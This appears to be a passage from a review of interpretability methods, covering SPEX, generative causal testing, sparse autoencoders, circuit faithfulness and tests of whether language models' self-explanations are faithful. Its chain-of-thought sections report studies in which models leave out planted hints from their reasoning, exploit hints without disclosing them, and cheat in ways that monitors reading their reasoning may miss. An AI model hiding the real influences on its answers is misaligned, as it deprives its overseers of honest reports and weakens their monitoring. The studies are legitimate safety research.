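SPEX treats the language model as a closed box and finds groups of inputs that jointly affect its output. Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", but removing only "never" makes the review negative, so the two words have to be considered as a pair.

The inputs can be words, sentences or parts of an image. The method hides some of them and records the model's output. If the output is a written answer, SPEX records how likely the model is to produce its original answer again. It thus reduces each run to one number, f(m), where the mask m has a 1 for each input that remains and a 0 for each hidden one. The same function can be written as

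f(m) = Σₖ (−1)^⟨m,k⟩ F(k).

Here k is a group of inputs, ⟨m,k⟩ is the number of inputs in the group that are not hidden, and F(k) is the group's weight. Hiding one more input in a group reverses the sign of the group's term.

For exclusive-or, where the output is 1 only if exactly one of the two inputs remains, this becomes

f(m) = 0.5 − 0.5 × (−1)^(m₁ + m₂).

Each input has a weight of zero on its own, and the pair has a weight of −0.5, so the formula records the interaction explicitly.

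Finding the important groups is difficult because there are so many candidates. A text of 128 sentences contains 349,632 groups of up to three sentences and about 276 million groups of up to five. SPEX assumes that only a few of these have large weights. It chooses its masks with an error-correcting code, a technique engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. Each set of masks mixes the weights of many groups, but if few weights are large, most mixtures contain at most one large weight. The method then shifts the masks systematically and records which shifts reverse the sign of that large weight. The pattern of reversals identifies the inputs in the group. SPEX uses the groups it finds to build a surrogate that predicts the model's output for any mask.

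SPEX needs about 3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log(n) runs for n inputs with the settings in the paper. If the logarithm is to base 2, explaining a single answer for a text of 128 sentences takes about 27,000 runs. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces the number of runs by training a set of small decision trees to imitate the language model and looking for interactions in the trees. It makes use of the fact that large interactions tend to include smaller ones among the same inputs. According to Sanchez and Yu, it describes the model about as well as SPEX with a tenth as many runs.

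Kang and colleagues measured descriptive accuracy as the share of variation in the model's output that the surrogate predicts on 10,000 new random masks. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score inputs separately. A random mask hides about half the text, so this mostly tests how well the surrogate predicts the model's response to badly damaged text. In a test closer to ordinary use, they hid only the inputs that each method ranked as most influential and measured how much the output changed. On long texts, SPEX again did better than methods that ignore interactions.

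For HotpotQA, they used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and treated each sentence as an input. People had already marked the sentences needed to answer each question. If S* is the set of marked sentences and Sᵢ is the i-th most important group that a method finds, its score is

(1/r) Σᵢ |S* ∩ Sᵢ| / |Sᵢ|,

averaged over the top r = 10 groups. A group of three sentences with two marked ones, for example, scores 2/3. SPEX scored higher than the other interaction methods. In one text of 128 sentences, its most important group of three consisted of exactly the three sentences that people had marked.

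This is encouraging but indirect evidence of descriptive accuracy, because Llama may not have used the sentences that people marked. Sanchez and Yu cite high scores on HotpotQA to justify the method's predictive accuracy. The main text of the SPEX paper does not report how often this version of Llama answers the questions correctly, and even a high score would not show that the model used the marked sentences.

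Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral dilemma, so that the runaway trolley was moving away from the five people. When they asked the model whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, it wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the largest negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. A researcher could test this by describing the same situation without those words.

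Sanchez and Yu give SPEX no credit for shared understanding, mainly because people find complicated interactions hard to interpret. They also give it none for prospective validation, because its findings have not yet led to a tested change in a model. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reading the interactions can be slow and that the method can fail when many interactions matter.

### Generative causal testing

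Singh and Yu are among the authors of generative causal testing, which Richard Antonello and colleagues introduced in 2024. It resembles DeepTune, the method that creates an image to excite a cell in the visual system, but it works with language and includes the follow-up experiment. Sanchez and Yu describe these steps:

1. The researchers record people's brain activity with fMRI, a type of brain scan. They fit a model that predicts the response of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, from a language model's numerical representation of the text.
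2. They keep the voxels that the model predicts well on new data.
3. They run the model on a large collection of text and find the short phrases that consistently produce the strongest predicted response.
4. A language model summarizes these phrases as a hypothesis, such as "this region responds to body parts".
5. A language model writes a new story designed to activate the region, and the researchers measure whether it does.

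Predictive accuracy is easier to define here than for open-ended text, because the model being interpreted predicts a measurable brain response. The method rediscovered some known specializations, such as areas that respond to body parts or to places. Tests with the new stories also confirmed some of its findings, though Sanchez and Yu report that success rates varied and were generally below the 80% they give for iRF. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the iRF rate concerns genes and the others concern brain regions.

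The researchers lower the grade for descriptive accuracy because the language model may oversimplify the phrases or invent a common theme. The final experiment does not correct this, because a region's response to stories about body parts would support the hypothesis about the brain even if the hypothesis misdescribes the fitted model. As in the fertilizer example, two errors may have cancelled. A failed experiment is also ambiguous, because the fitted model may be wrong about the brain, the summary may be wrong about the fitted model, or the story may not express the idea well. Researchers could separate these possibilities by first running the fitted model on the new story. If it predicts a strong response and the brain doesn't produce one, the fitted model is wrong about the brain.

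A successful story about body parts may also contain more physical description than an ordinary story, and the region may be responding to that. Comparing the story with an equally descriptive one about furniture would help rule this out.

### Whether the grades are reliable

Yu is an author of the original papers on all four methods. The scheme also grew out of her group's work on iRF, so iRF's top grades are unsurprising. The grades could still be right. Sanchez and Yu know the methods well, they give only one "robust" grade in total to the three newer methods, and they present those three as brief demonstrations. But the comparison doesn't show how iRF would do against methods from other groups, or under a scheme that someone else designed.

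Sanchez and Yu report no test of whether different graders would reach the same grades. Of the 20 grades in their table, 13 are "partial", 4 are "robust" and 3 are "unaddressed". Two people who assigned grades at random in these proportions would agree about 49% of the time, so a future study would have to show agreement well above that. The boundaries between grades are unclear. For transferability, they ask for tests on dozens of tasks, yet they grade iRF "partial" with three biological studies and some simulations, and SPEX "partial" with a handful of datasets. They have published a form for grading other methods, which independent researchers could use to find out where their grades differ.

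A more basic problem is that the new wording makes descriptive accuracy depend partly on the audience. In 2019, it measured how well a method captured what a model had learned, regardless of who read the result. In the 2026 version, the output must reflect the system's internal decision-making and also be understandable to the intended audience "without sacrificing fidelity". The same circuit could therefore have higher descriptive accuracy for an engineer than for a urologist. The 2019 framework would treat that difference as one of relevancy.

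The change makes the grades harder to use. CD-T's "partial" for the three criteria could mean that the circuit fails to preserve 54% of the model's score, or that urologists find it hard to read. These problems call for different responses, since adding attention heads might preserve more of the score but would make the circuit even harder to read. The reference to internal decision-making also fits SPEX poorly, because the tests of that method compare only outputs.

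A reasonable argument for the new wording is that people act on what they think an explanation means. Jacovi and Goldberg used highlighted words to show that readers can draw a false conclusion from an output that is correct in a narrow sense, and a developer who checks only the output would miss this. But TRUST already has a tier for whether different groups understand an interpretation in the same way. Grading fidelity separately would let a hospital see whether it needs a more accurate method or a clearer presentation of the one it has.

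## Language models' explanations of their own answers

Sanchez and Yu graded procedures that researchers apply to a model from outside. A language model can also write its own account of why it gave an answer, which researchers call a self-explanation. Anyone who can use a chatbot can ask for one.

Descriptive accuracy is harder to establish for self-explanations because the model being explained also writes the explanation. LIME follows the same procedure for every model, so if it describes one classifier accurately, that is some evidence that it will describe another accurately. With self-explanations, each new model is also a new interpretation method, which researchers have to test separately. *From Plausible to Actionable* gives further reasons for doubt. A model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer, without access to a record of how it produced the answer. Developers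 train models to write coherent and helpful text, and models tend to agree with their users, so an explanation may please people whether or not it describes the model accurately. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

Like other interpretations, a self-explanation may be about the world or about the model. "This patient probably has heart disease because he has chest pain" may be a claim about the patient or about what led the model to its answer.

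### Explanations before and after the answer

Sun distinguishes free-text explanations from chains of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step before it answers. The order matters because a language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. A chain of thought can therefore help cause the answer, whereas an explanation written afterwards can at most describe the cause correctly. For example, if a model writes "1 × 2 × 3 = 6" and then answers 6, the written steps may have produced the answer, although the model might have reached 6 without them.

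Developers train reasoning models, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought before responding to the user. The response may include another explanation, and its reasons can differ from those in the chain of thought.

### Inserting a hint

One way to test an explanation is to plant an influence on the answer and see whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test for chains of thought in 2023. As Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) describe it in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, the researchers add a suggested answer to a question, or show the model example questions whose answer is always "A". If this changes the model's answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, they count the explanation as unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues found that these influences systematically changed models' answers without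 appearing in their reasoning.

Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025, using six types of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that a chain of thought is complete. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

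Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong option. He counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option. For the five hints that consisted of text, this happened in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that it depended on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more likely to acknowledge the hint.

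In a second method, Young searched the reasoning for telltale words, such as "professor", then sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

| What the hint claimed | Cases | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
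| Data attached to the question list this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most about hints that give a professor's opinion. The word search counted any mention of the opinion, while Claude judged whether the reasoning relied on it. A model might mention the professor and then present the answer as its own conclusion. The percentages therefore depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, his broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model explain the difference, so we can't conclude from the two studies that reasoning text has become more faithful since 2025.

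Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that a language model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, and warns against relying on single runs. Young chose settings that reduce this variation, but he ran each question only once without a hint and once with each hint. If a model would have switched without the hint, an explanation that leaves the hint out is correct.

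Young then used a rough keyword search to compare the reasoning text with the response to the user. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the responses did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognized. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one answer, so a short response might leave out every reason. Either way, someone who reads only the response will usually not learn about the hint. Readers also cannot assume that reasoning text will stay as informative, since OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning text of its GPT-6 Astra model is less informative to monitors.

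A hint test shows whether a model reports one influence that researchers planted, but not whether it would report other influences or whether the rest of its explanation is true. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If the study had used only harmful hints, the model's explanations would have looked almost complete.

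### Editing or cutting the reasoning

Researchers can check whether a model's chain of thought influences its answer by changing the chain of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the text short, inserted a mistake, reworded the beginning or replaced the whole text with dots. If the answer stays the same after a cut or a mistake, they take the reasoning to be post hoc, meaning the model didn't need it to reach the answer.

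They found that how much the models' answers depended on their written reasoning varied considerably from task to task. The dependence was strongest on AQuA and LogiQA, two sets of problems that involve logical reasoning, possibly because the models could not do these problems well without writing out the steps. It rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that this result came from a single family of models and examines whether it holds for others.

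An unchanged answer does not prove that the explanation was false. Suppose researchers change "1 × 2 × 3 = 6" to "1 × 2 × 3 = 8" and the model still answers 6. It may have corrected the mistake, or it may be able to multiply the numbers without writing out the calculation. Its original explanation could still describe the calculation correctly. Parcalabescu and Frank make a related objection. The test depends on the model needing the chain of thought, but in Lanham and colleagues' experiments the chain of thought improved accuracy only slightly.

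Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, combined the hint test with an exchange of reasoning texts. Let x be a question and x_h the same question with a hint. Let c be the reasoning the model writes without the hint and c_h the reasoning it writes with it, where c_h doesn't mention the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c),

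indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

The direct effect is the change in p from adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning, and the indirect effect is the change from replacing the reasoning without adding the hint. If p is 0.10 with neither change, 0.40 with only the hint and 0.50 with only the new reasoning, the direct effect is 0.30 and the indirect effect is 0.40.

When a hint was attributed to a professor, the indirect effect was statistically distinguishable from zero for all three small models tested, on all three sets of questions. The reasoning therefore helped produce the answer even though it didn't mention the hint. This is good evidence against dismissing such text as having no effect on the answer, but it doesn't establish that the text informs the reader. A model could write a bad argument for the professor's answer and then follow it. The indirect effect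 would then be large, but the reader still wouldn't know about the professor's hint.

### Asking for the decisive words and removing them

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), Madsen, Chandar and Reddy asked for explanations that they could check by running the model again. For film reviews, they asked the model to list the words whose removal would make it impossible to tell whether the review was positive or negative. They replaced those words with a "redacted" marker and asked for a classification in a new session, where the model could not see the earlier request. They counted the list as faithful if the model now answered "unknown".

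They also asked models to redact the text themselves, or to make a small edit that would reverse the answer. In one example, Llama 2 classified an applicant with a biology degree as not a good fit for a senior software job. When asked for an edit that would reverse this answer, it replaced the degree with one in computer science. In a new session, it classified the applicant with the edited résumé as a good fit.

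The results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. For film reviews, edits worked best with Llama 2, word lists with Mistral and redactions with Falcon 40B. But the largest Llama 2 model's edits passed consistently only on film reviews, and its word lists did well only on two other tasks. Rewording the prompts made little difference. These models date from 2023, so the rankings are now mainly of historical interest. The uneven results are still a reason to test each kind of explanation separately.

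If a word list passes the test, the listed words were jointly necessary for the answer. Madsen and colleagues note that a model could also pass by redacting the whole text, though they didn't see this happen. Failure is harder to interpret. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that a language model may ignore the input and answer from what it already knows, and some models still predict a sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses one. In that case the listed words weren't necessary, so the explanation was wrong. But the unnatural input may also have affected the result, as in other ablation tests.

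The edited résumé shows only that changing the degree was enough to reverse the answer. Adding ten years of programming experience might also have reversed it, so the test can't establish that the degree was the main reason for the rejection.

### Comparing the causes of the answer and the explanation

If an explanation gives the real reasons for an answer, we might expect the same parts of the input to influence both. Parcalabescu and Frank test this by using Shapley values to calculate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. Their score, CC-SHAP, is high when the two patterns are similar.

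*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) extends the comparison to the model's internal states using activation patching, which requires three kinds of run. The model first processes the original question. For the second run, the researchers replace a few words so that a different answer becomes correct. In the third, they keep the replaced words but restore one internal state from the first run. If the probability of the original answer is 0.9 in the first run, 0.2 in the second and 0.5 in the third, that state has an effect of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

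They repeat this for each layer and each word position from the replaced words onward, once for the answer and once for the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity of the two sets of effects, which is 1 if the two sets differ only in overall size. With just two states, effects of (0.4, 0.1) on the answer and (0.2, 0.05) on the explanation give a score of 1. If the effects on the explanation were (0.1, 0.4), the score would be about 0.47.

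Yeo and colleagues tested six versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 100 examples from each of three tasks. Versions trained to follow instructions scored higher than the untuned versions in all nine comparisons, but the highest score was only 0.51. The results differed sharply from those of CC-SHAP. When the smallest untuned model had to recognize statements that contradict common sense, its explanations scored 0.82 on CC-SHAP and −0.06 on activation patching. Yeo and colleagues consider their test more reliable because Shapley values require running the model on unnatural combinations of words.

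Both methods compare what the answer depends on with what the explanation depends on, but neither checks what the explanation claims. Suppose a model rejects an applicant because she is a woman and then writes that she lacks experience. If her sex also influenced the explanation, the score could be high even though the explanation is false.

Yeo and colleagues also asked whether more plausible explanations were more faithful by this measure. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the explanations on qualities such as clarity and sufficiency, with human-written explanations as references. They found a positive correlation between plausibility and measured faithfulness on both tasks they examined, but urge caution because the sample was small. The comparison is between models, and larger, instruction-trained models tended to score well on both. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the more convincing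 of two explanations by the same model is more likely to be faithful, which is what a user would want to know. GPT-4o's ratings may also differ from people's. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people found self-explanations very convincing, but plausibility was not correlated with how well the explanations helped people predict the model's behaviour.

### Whether the tests measure only consistency

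Parcalabescu and Frank argue that most tests of self-explanations measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with one another. They consider consistency "necessary, but not sufficient" for faithfulness, because a model might use one internal process to answer and another to explain, yet always produce consistent outputs. They ran the main tests on 11 open models and five tasks and found that the tests produced different results for the same models and data. They say the same limitation applies to their own test, CC-SHAP, which they describe only as a step toward measuring faithfulness.

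Madsen and colleagues suggest instead that a model might imitate how people answer and explain so well that its explanations would be consistent, and therefore faithful, even if it had no knowledge of its own workings.

An explanation can be right about a model's behaviour without describing the process inside, as with the two programs that add whole numbers by different methods. Suppose a model's explanation is that it rejects applicants without a computer science degree, and its decision on every résumé anyone tries fits that rule. This is enough for an employer who wants to know whether the hiring rule is legal, but not for an engineer who wants to find the part of the network that applies it. The objection therefore limits what consistency tests can establish, but it doesn't make them useless as tests of descriptive accuracy.

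The objection is weaker against tests that edit a chain of thought. The written reasoning is a step between the question and the answer, so editing it tests the process as well as the output. "Necessary" is also too strong for the hint test, since an explanation that leaves out a hint can be true but incomplete.

### One self-explanation judged by the three criteria

The prediction test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used 7,000 pairs of similar questions from health, business and ethics, with five language models as observers. Each observer saw the tested model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second. The score is

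(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 tested models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This is evidence that a self-explanation is more than a guess any well-informed outsider could make.

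But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to decide what a car should do when going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

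Predictive accuracy matters little in this example because the dilemma has no recorded correct answer. Descriptive accuracy is poor because the stated principle implies going straight in both cases, so it can't be the general rule behind the choices. Relevancy depends on the reader. Someone looking for an argument for inaction might learn something from the explanation. An auditor checking whether the model treats men and women equally would learn much more from the pair of choices, and the explanation alone would mislead her.

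The table gives the part of the assessment to which each test could contribute.

| Test | What it could establish about the dilemma | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a hint | Whether the model mentions a planted suggestion that changed its choice | Descriptive accuracy, for one omission |
| Edit the reasoning | Whether the principle, if written before the choice, influenced it | Descriptive accuracy, for the process |
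| Remove the decisive words | Whether the choice needed the words that the model calls decisive | Descriptive accuracy, for behaviour |
| Compare internal causes | Whether the choice and the explanation depend on the same details | Descriptive accuracy, in part |
| Predict similar choices | Whether the explanation helps an observer foresee the second choice | Descriptive accuracy, for behaviour; relevancy, if the reader wants to predict the model |

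None of these tests measures predictive accuracy. In Young's experiment, every hint pointed to a wrong option, so a model that openly followed the professor's hint could accurately describe how it reached a wrong answer.

### Whether incomplete reasoning is good enough

Zaman and Srivastava argue that researchers often mistake an incomplete explanation for an unfaithful one. A network's computation is spread over many parts at once, so a short text has to leave most of it out. In their experiments with small models, the hint test classified at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful. They then tested these chains of thought another way, by altering the model's parameters to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For one of the Llama models, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test. The steps were therefore connected to how the model reached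 its answer, although the text had left out the hint.

They also generated many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. With 16 attempts and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% for one Gemma model but below 50% for the other two small models. They take the increase with more attempts as a sign that the models could report the professor's influence but often left it out for lack of space. Extra attempts made little difference with two less conspicuous hints.

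This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the chance of at least one mention can't fall as attempts increase. A model that mentions the professor in a random tenth of its texts would mention him at least once in 16 attempts about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). If it almost never mentions the other hints, its curve for those will be nearly flat. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the measure can't distinguish between the two interpretations for a single question, though they think the overall pattern favours theirs. The language model that judged whether a text mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the unlearning test on texts that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

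Even if omissions are common, a chain of thought may be good enough for a particular purpose. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning text can remain highly informative for monitoring without reflecting the whole computation. Suppose a programming model cheats on 10% of its tasks. If its reasoning reveals the cheating in 60% of those cases and never indicates cheating where there was none, a developer who reads it will catch most of the cheating. Among the tasks whose reasoning shows no cheating, the model will have cheated on only about 4%.

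This works only if the reasoning doesn't usually omit the fact the developer is looking for. If it reveals only 2% of cheating, the rate at which the models in Anthropic's study mentioned the hints they had learned to exploit, then reasoning that shows no cheating lowers the probability of cheating only from 10% to 9.8%. Young also cites Meek and colleagues, who found that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors. Developers therefore need to measure how often the reasoning reveals a behaviour in cases where they know it occurred.

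*From Plausible to Actionable* proposes that people treat self-explanations as arguments to examine. For example, a model could list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The paper still says that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". This is too strict when the doctor can check every listed symptom against the patient's record, because she is then acting on facts about the patient. It is right when a bank tells a regulator that its model ignored an applicant's sex just because the model's explanation didn't mention it.

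## Explanations of a language model's internal parts

Researchers with access to a language model can examine its activations as well as its own explanation of an answer. Activations are the numbers the model computes between reading its input and writing its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as "long lists of numbers". Each layer of the network produces one such list for every piece of the text. A single number in the list rarely means anything to a person, so a printout of the whole list would explain almost nothing.

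Researchers have tried to break these lists into labelled features, trace the parts of the network that carry out a task, and translate a list into English. Each approach has its own usual score, but none fully measures descriptive accuracy.

### Features found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few components, called features. The first half of the network, the encoder, gives every feature i a strength zᵢ and sets all but a few of the strengths to zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's direction dᵢ, which is a list as long as the activation, and adds the results to a constant list b:

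ĥ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ.

Suppose b is zero, one active feature has strength 3 and direction (1, 0), and another has strength 1 and direction (0, 1). The reconstruction ĥ is (3, 1). If the real activation was (3.2, 0.9), the squared error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Training makes this error small over many texts. An autoencoder usually has many more features than the activation has numbers. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used 64 times as many features as numbers and allowed 32 features to be active at once.

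Reconstruction error measures how well the features together reproduce the activation. It doesn't show that the model uses those particular features, because other sets of directions might add up to nearly the same activation. In a stricter test, researchers replace the original activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. If the reconstruction raises the model's error by 0.1 and zeros raise it by 2.0, the reconstruction does 5% as much damage. This test links the features to the model's output, but only as a group.

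The features start without names, so a language model reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and writes a label for it, such as "apologies". Researchers then test whether a language model can predict from the label alone where the feature is active. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Three autoencoder designs did about equally well on this measure and in people's ratings of the features. A label based on the strongest passages may not fit passages where the feature is weaker, so *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also scored labels on randomly chosen fragments of text.

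Šekrst and Geld repeat a warning from the OpenAI researchers who first automated this kind of labelling. A label can score well even if it describes something that is only correlated with what the feature does. Suppose a feature responds to long sentences, and most long sentences in the test come from contracts. The label "legal language" would score well on that test but poorly on novels with long sentences. The score also covers only what activates the feature. To find out how the feature affects the model's answers, a researcher has to change the feature's strength and run the model.

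### Features from untrained networks

Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps by randomising a network's weights, and Heap and colleagues applied the same test to sparse autoencoders. Heap and colleagues used several models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they ran the trained models with a new random list of numbers for each word every time it appeared, so that no feature could correspond to a particular word.

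They trained autoencoders on each version, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a Llama model label them. Llama then read passages with certain words marked and judged from the label whether the marks showed where the feature was active. For the largest model in the study, labels from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained one, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too.

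A random network hasn't learned any relationships, so high scores can't be evidence that the features describe what a model has learned. The score tests whether a label fits a feature, but not whether training produced the feature. The labels may still be true. A random network can respond consistently to the word "bank", and the label "the word bank" would then describe the feature correctly. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve structure already present in the text, and that the autoencoder may describe this structure faithfully.

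Checking predictive accuracy would identify a random network, because such a network predicts text very badly. The check is less useful for a trained model, which predicts well as a whole but may contain both features it learned and features that only reflect its input.

Heap and colleagues also tried a measure that does distinguish trained models from random ones, the entropy of the words on which a feature is active. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four has 2 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where they expected more abstract features. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The gap in label scores between trained and random models was clearer in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap in one-layer models. Heap and colleagues therefore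 consider the usual scores useful but insufficient, and recommend routine comparisons with random networks.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. In some versions, the encoder or the decoder stayed frozen while the rest learned. In a test that used five features at a time to detect a property of the text, the frozen versions came within 3–8% of fully trained autoencoders. Success in this test is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions the model uses.

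### Circuits and the share of behaviour they preserve

A circuit is a set of a model's parts that supposedly carries out a task. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remains, as Hsu and colleagues did with pathology reports. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how the result depends on the kind of ablation.

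Their main example is a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified by hand in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. If a sentence says that John and Mary went to the store and that John bought flowers for someone, the model should continue with "Mary". A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. Write M for the logits of the full model and F for the logits after the ablation. The circuit's score is

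(F_Mary − F_John) / (M_Mary − M_John) × 100%.

Suppose the full model's logit for "Mary" is 4 higher than its logit for "John". The circuit contributes 3 of this difference, and one part outside it contributes 1. The score depends on what the researchers replace the outside part's output with.

| Replacement for the outside part's output | Its contribution | Remaining difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
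| Zero | 0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Its average over similar sentences | 0.5 | 3.5 | 87.5% |
| Its output on another sentence | −0.2 | 2.8 | 70% |

The circuit is the same in every row. A score can also exceed 100%. If the circuit contributed 5 and the outside part −1, the full model's total would be 4, and replacing the outside part with zero would give 5/4, or 125%. The circuit alone would give the right name a larger advantage than GPT-2 does. It would be better at the task but a worse description of the model, because it leaves out a part that works against the right answer.

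Kevin Wang and colleagues replaced the parts outside the circuit with their averages and reported a score of 87%. Scores were substantially higher when Miller and colleagues ablated connections between parts rather than whole parts. When they used the connections and word positions that the original circuit specified, the median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because that version best represents the original hypothesis. Scores fell when they took replacement outputs from other sentences, or ablated the outside parts at every position in the sentence.

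The score also depends on whether we average the differences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose that the full model's differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%, although it doesn't match the model on either sentence. If we calculate the percentages first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that GPT-2's circuit also scored substantially higher when they calculated the percentages first. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's difference is close to zero.

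Even knowing how a small network works doesn't settle which ablation is correct. Miller and colleagues used a network that computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input of a given length. The connection seems unnecessary if its signal is replaced with the signal from another input, because nothing changes, but it seems essential if the signal is replaced with zero, because the positions are lost. In an earlier benchmark, researchers had used zero ablation to define the correct circuit but searched for it by substituting signals from another input, and their three search algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both steps, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

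Miller and colleagues, who build software for these tests, still consider circuits worth studying, but they ask researchers to state which task a circuit is meant to perform. In GPT-2, replacing the outputs of components outside the circuit with zero tests whether the circuit can work out that a name should come next and choose the right one. Replacing them with averages tests only whether it can choose the right name, given that a name comes next. A circuit's score therefore measures descriptive accuracy only for the behaviour that the replacement leaves the circuit to perform.

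Researchers can test a more specific claim by intervening inside the circuit. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In their diagram of the model's features, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced this feature with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which is evidence that the Texas feature contributed to the original answer. The features came from a second network that the researchers had trained to imitate Claude, so the diagram partly describes that network, but the changed answer came from Claude itself.

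### Putting an activation into words

Features need labels and circuits need an expert to read them. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) produces a description in English directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the language model they wanted to explain:

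1. They take one activation, h, from one layer at one position in a text.
2. The first copy, called the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens (pieces of words).
3. The second copy, called the reconstructor, reads only the description and computes a new list of numbers, ĥ.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer when ĥ is close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

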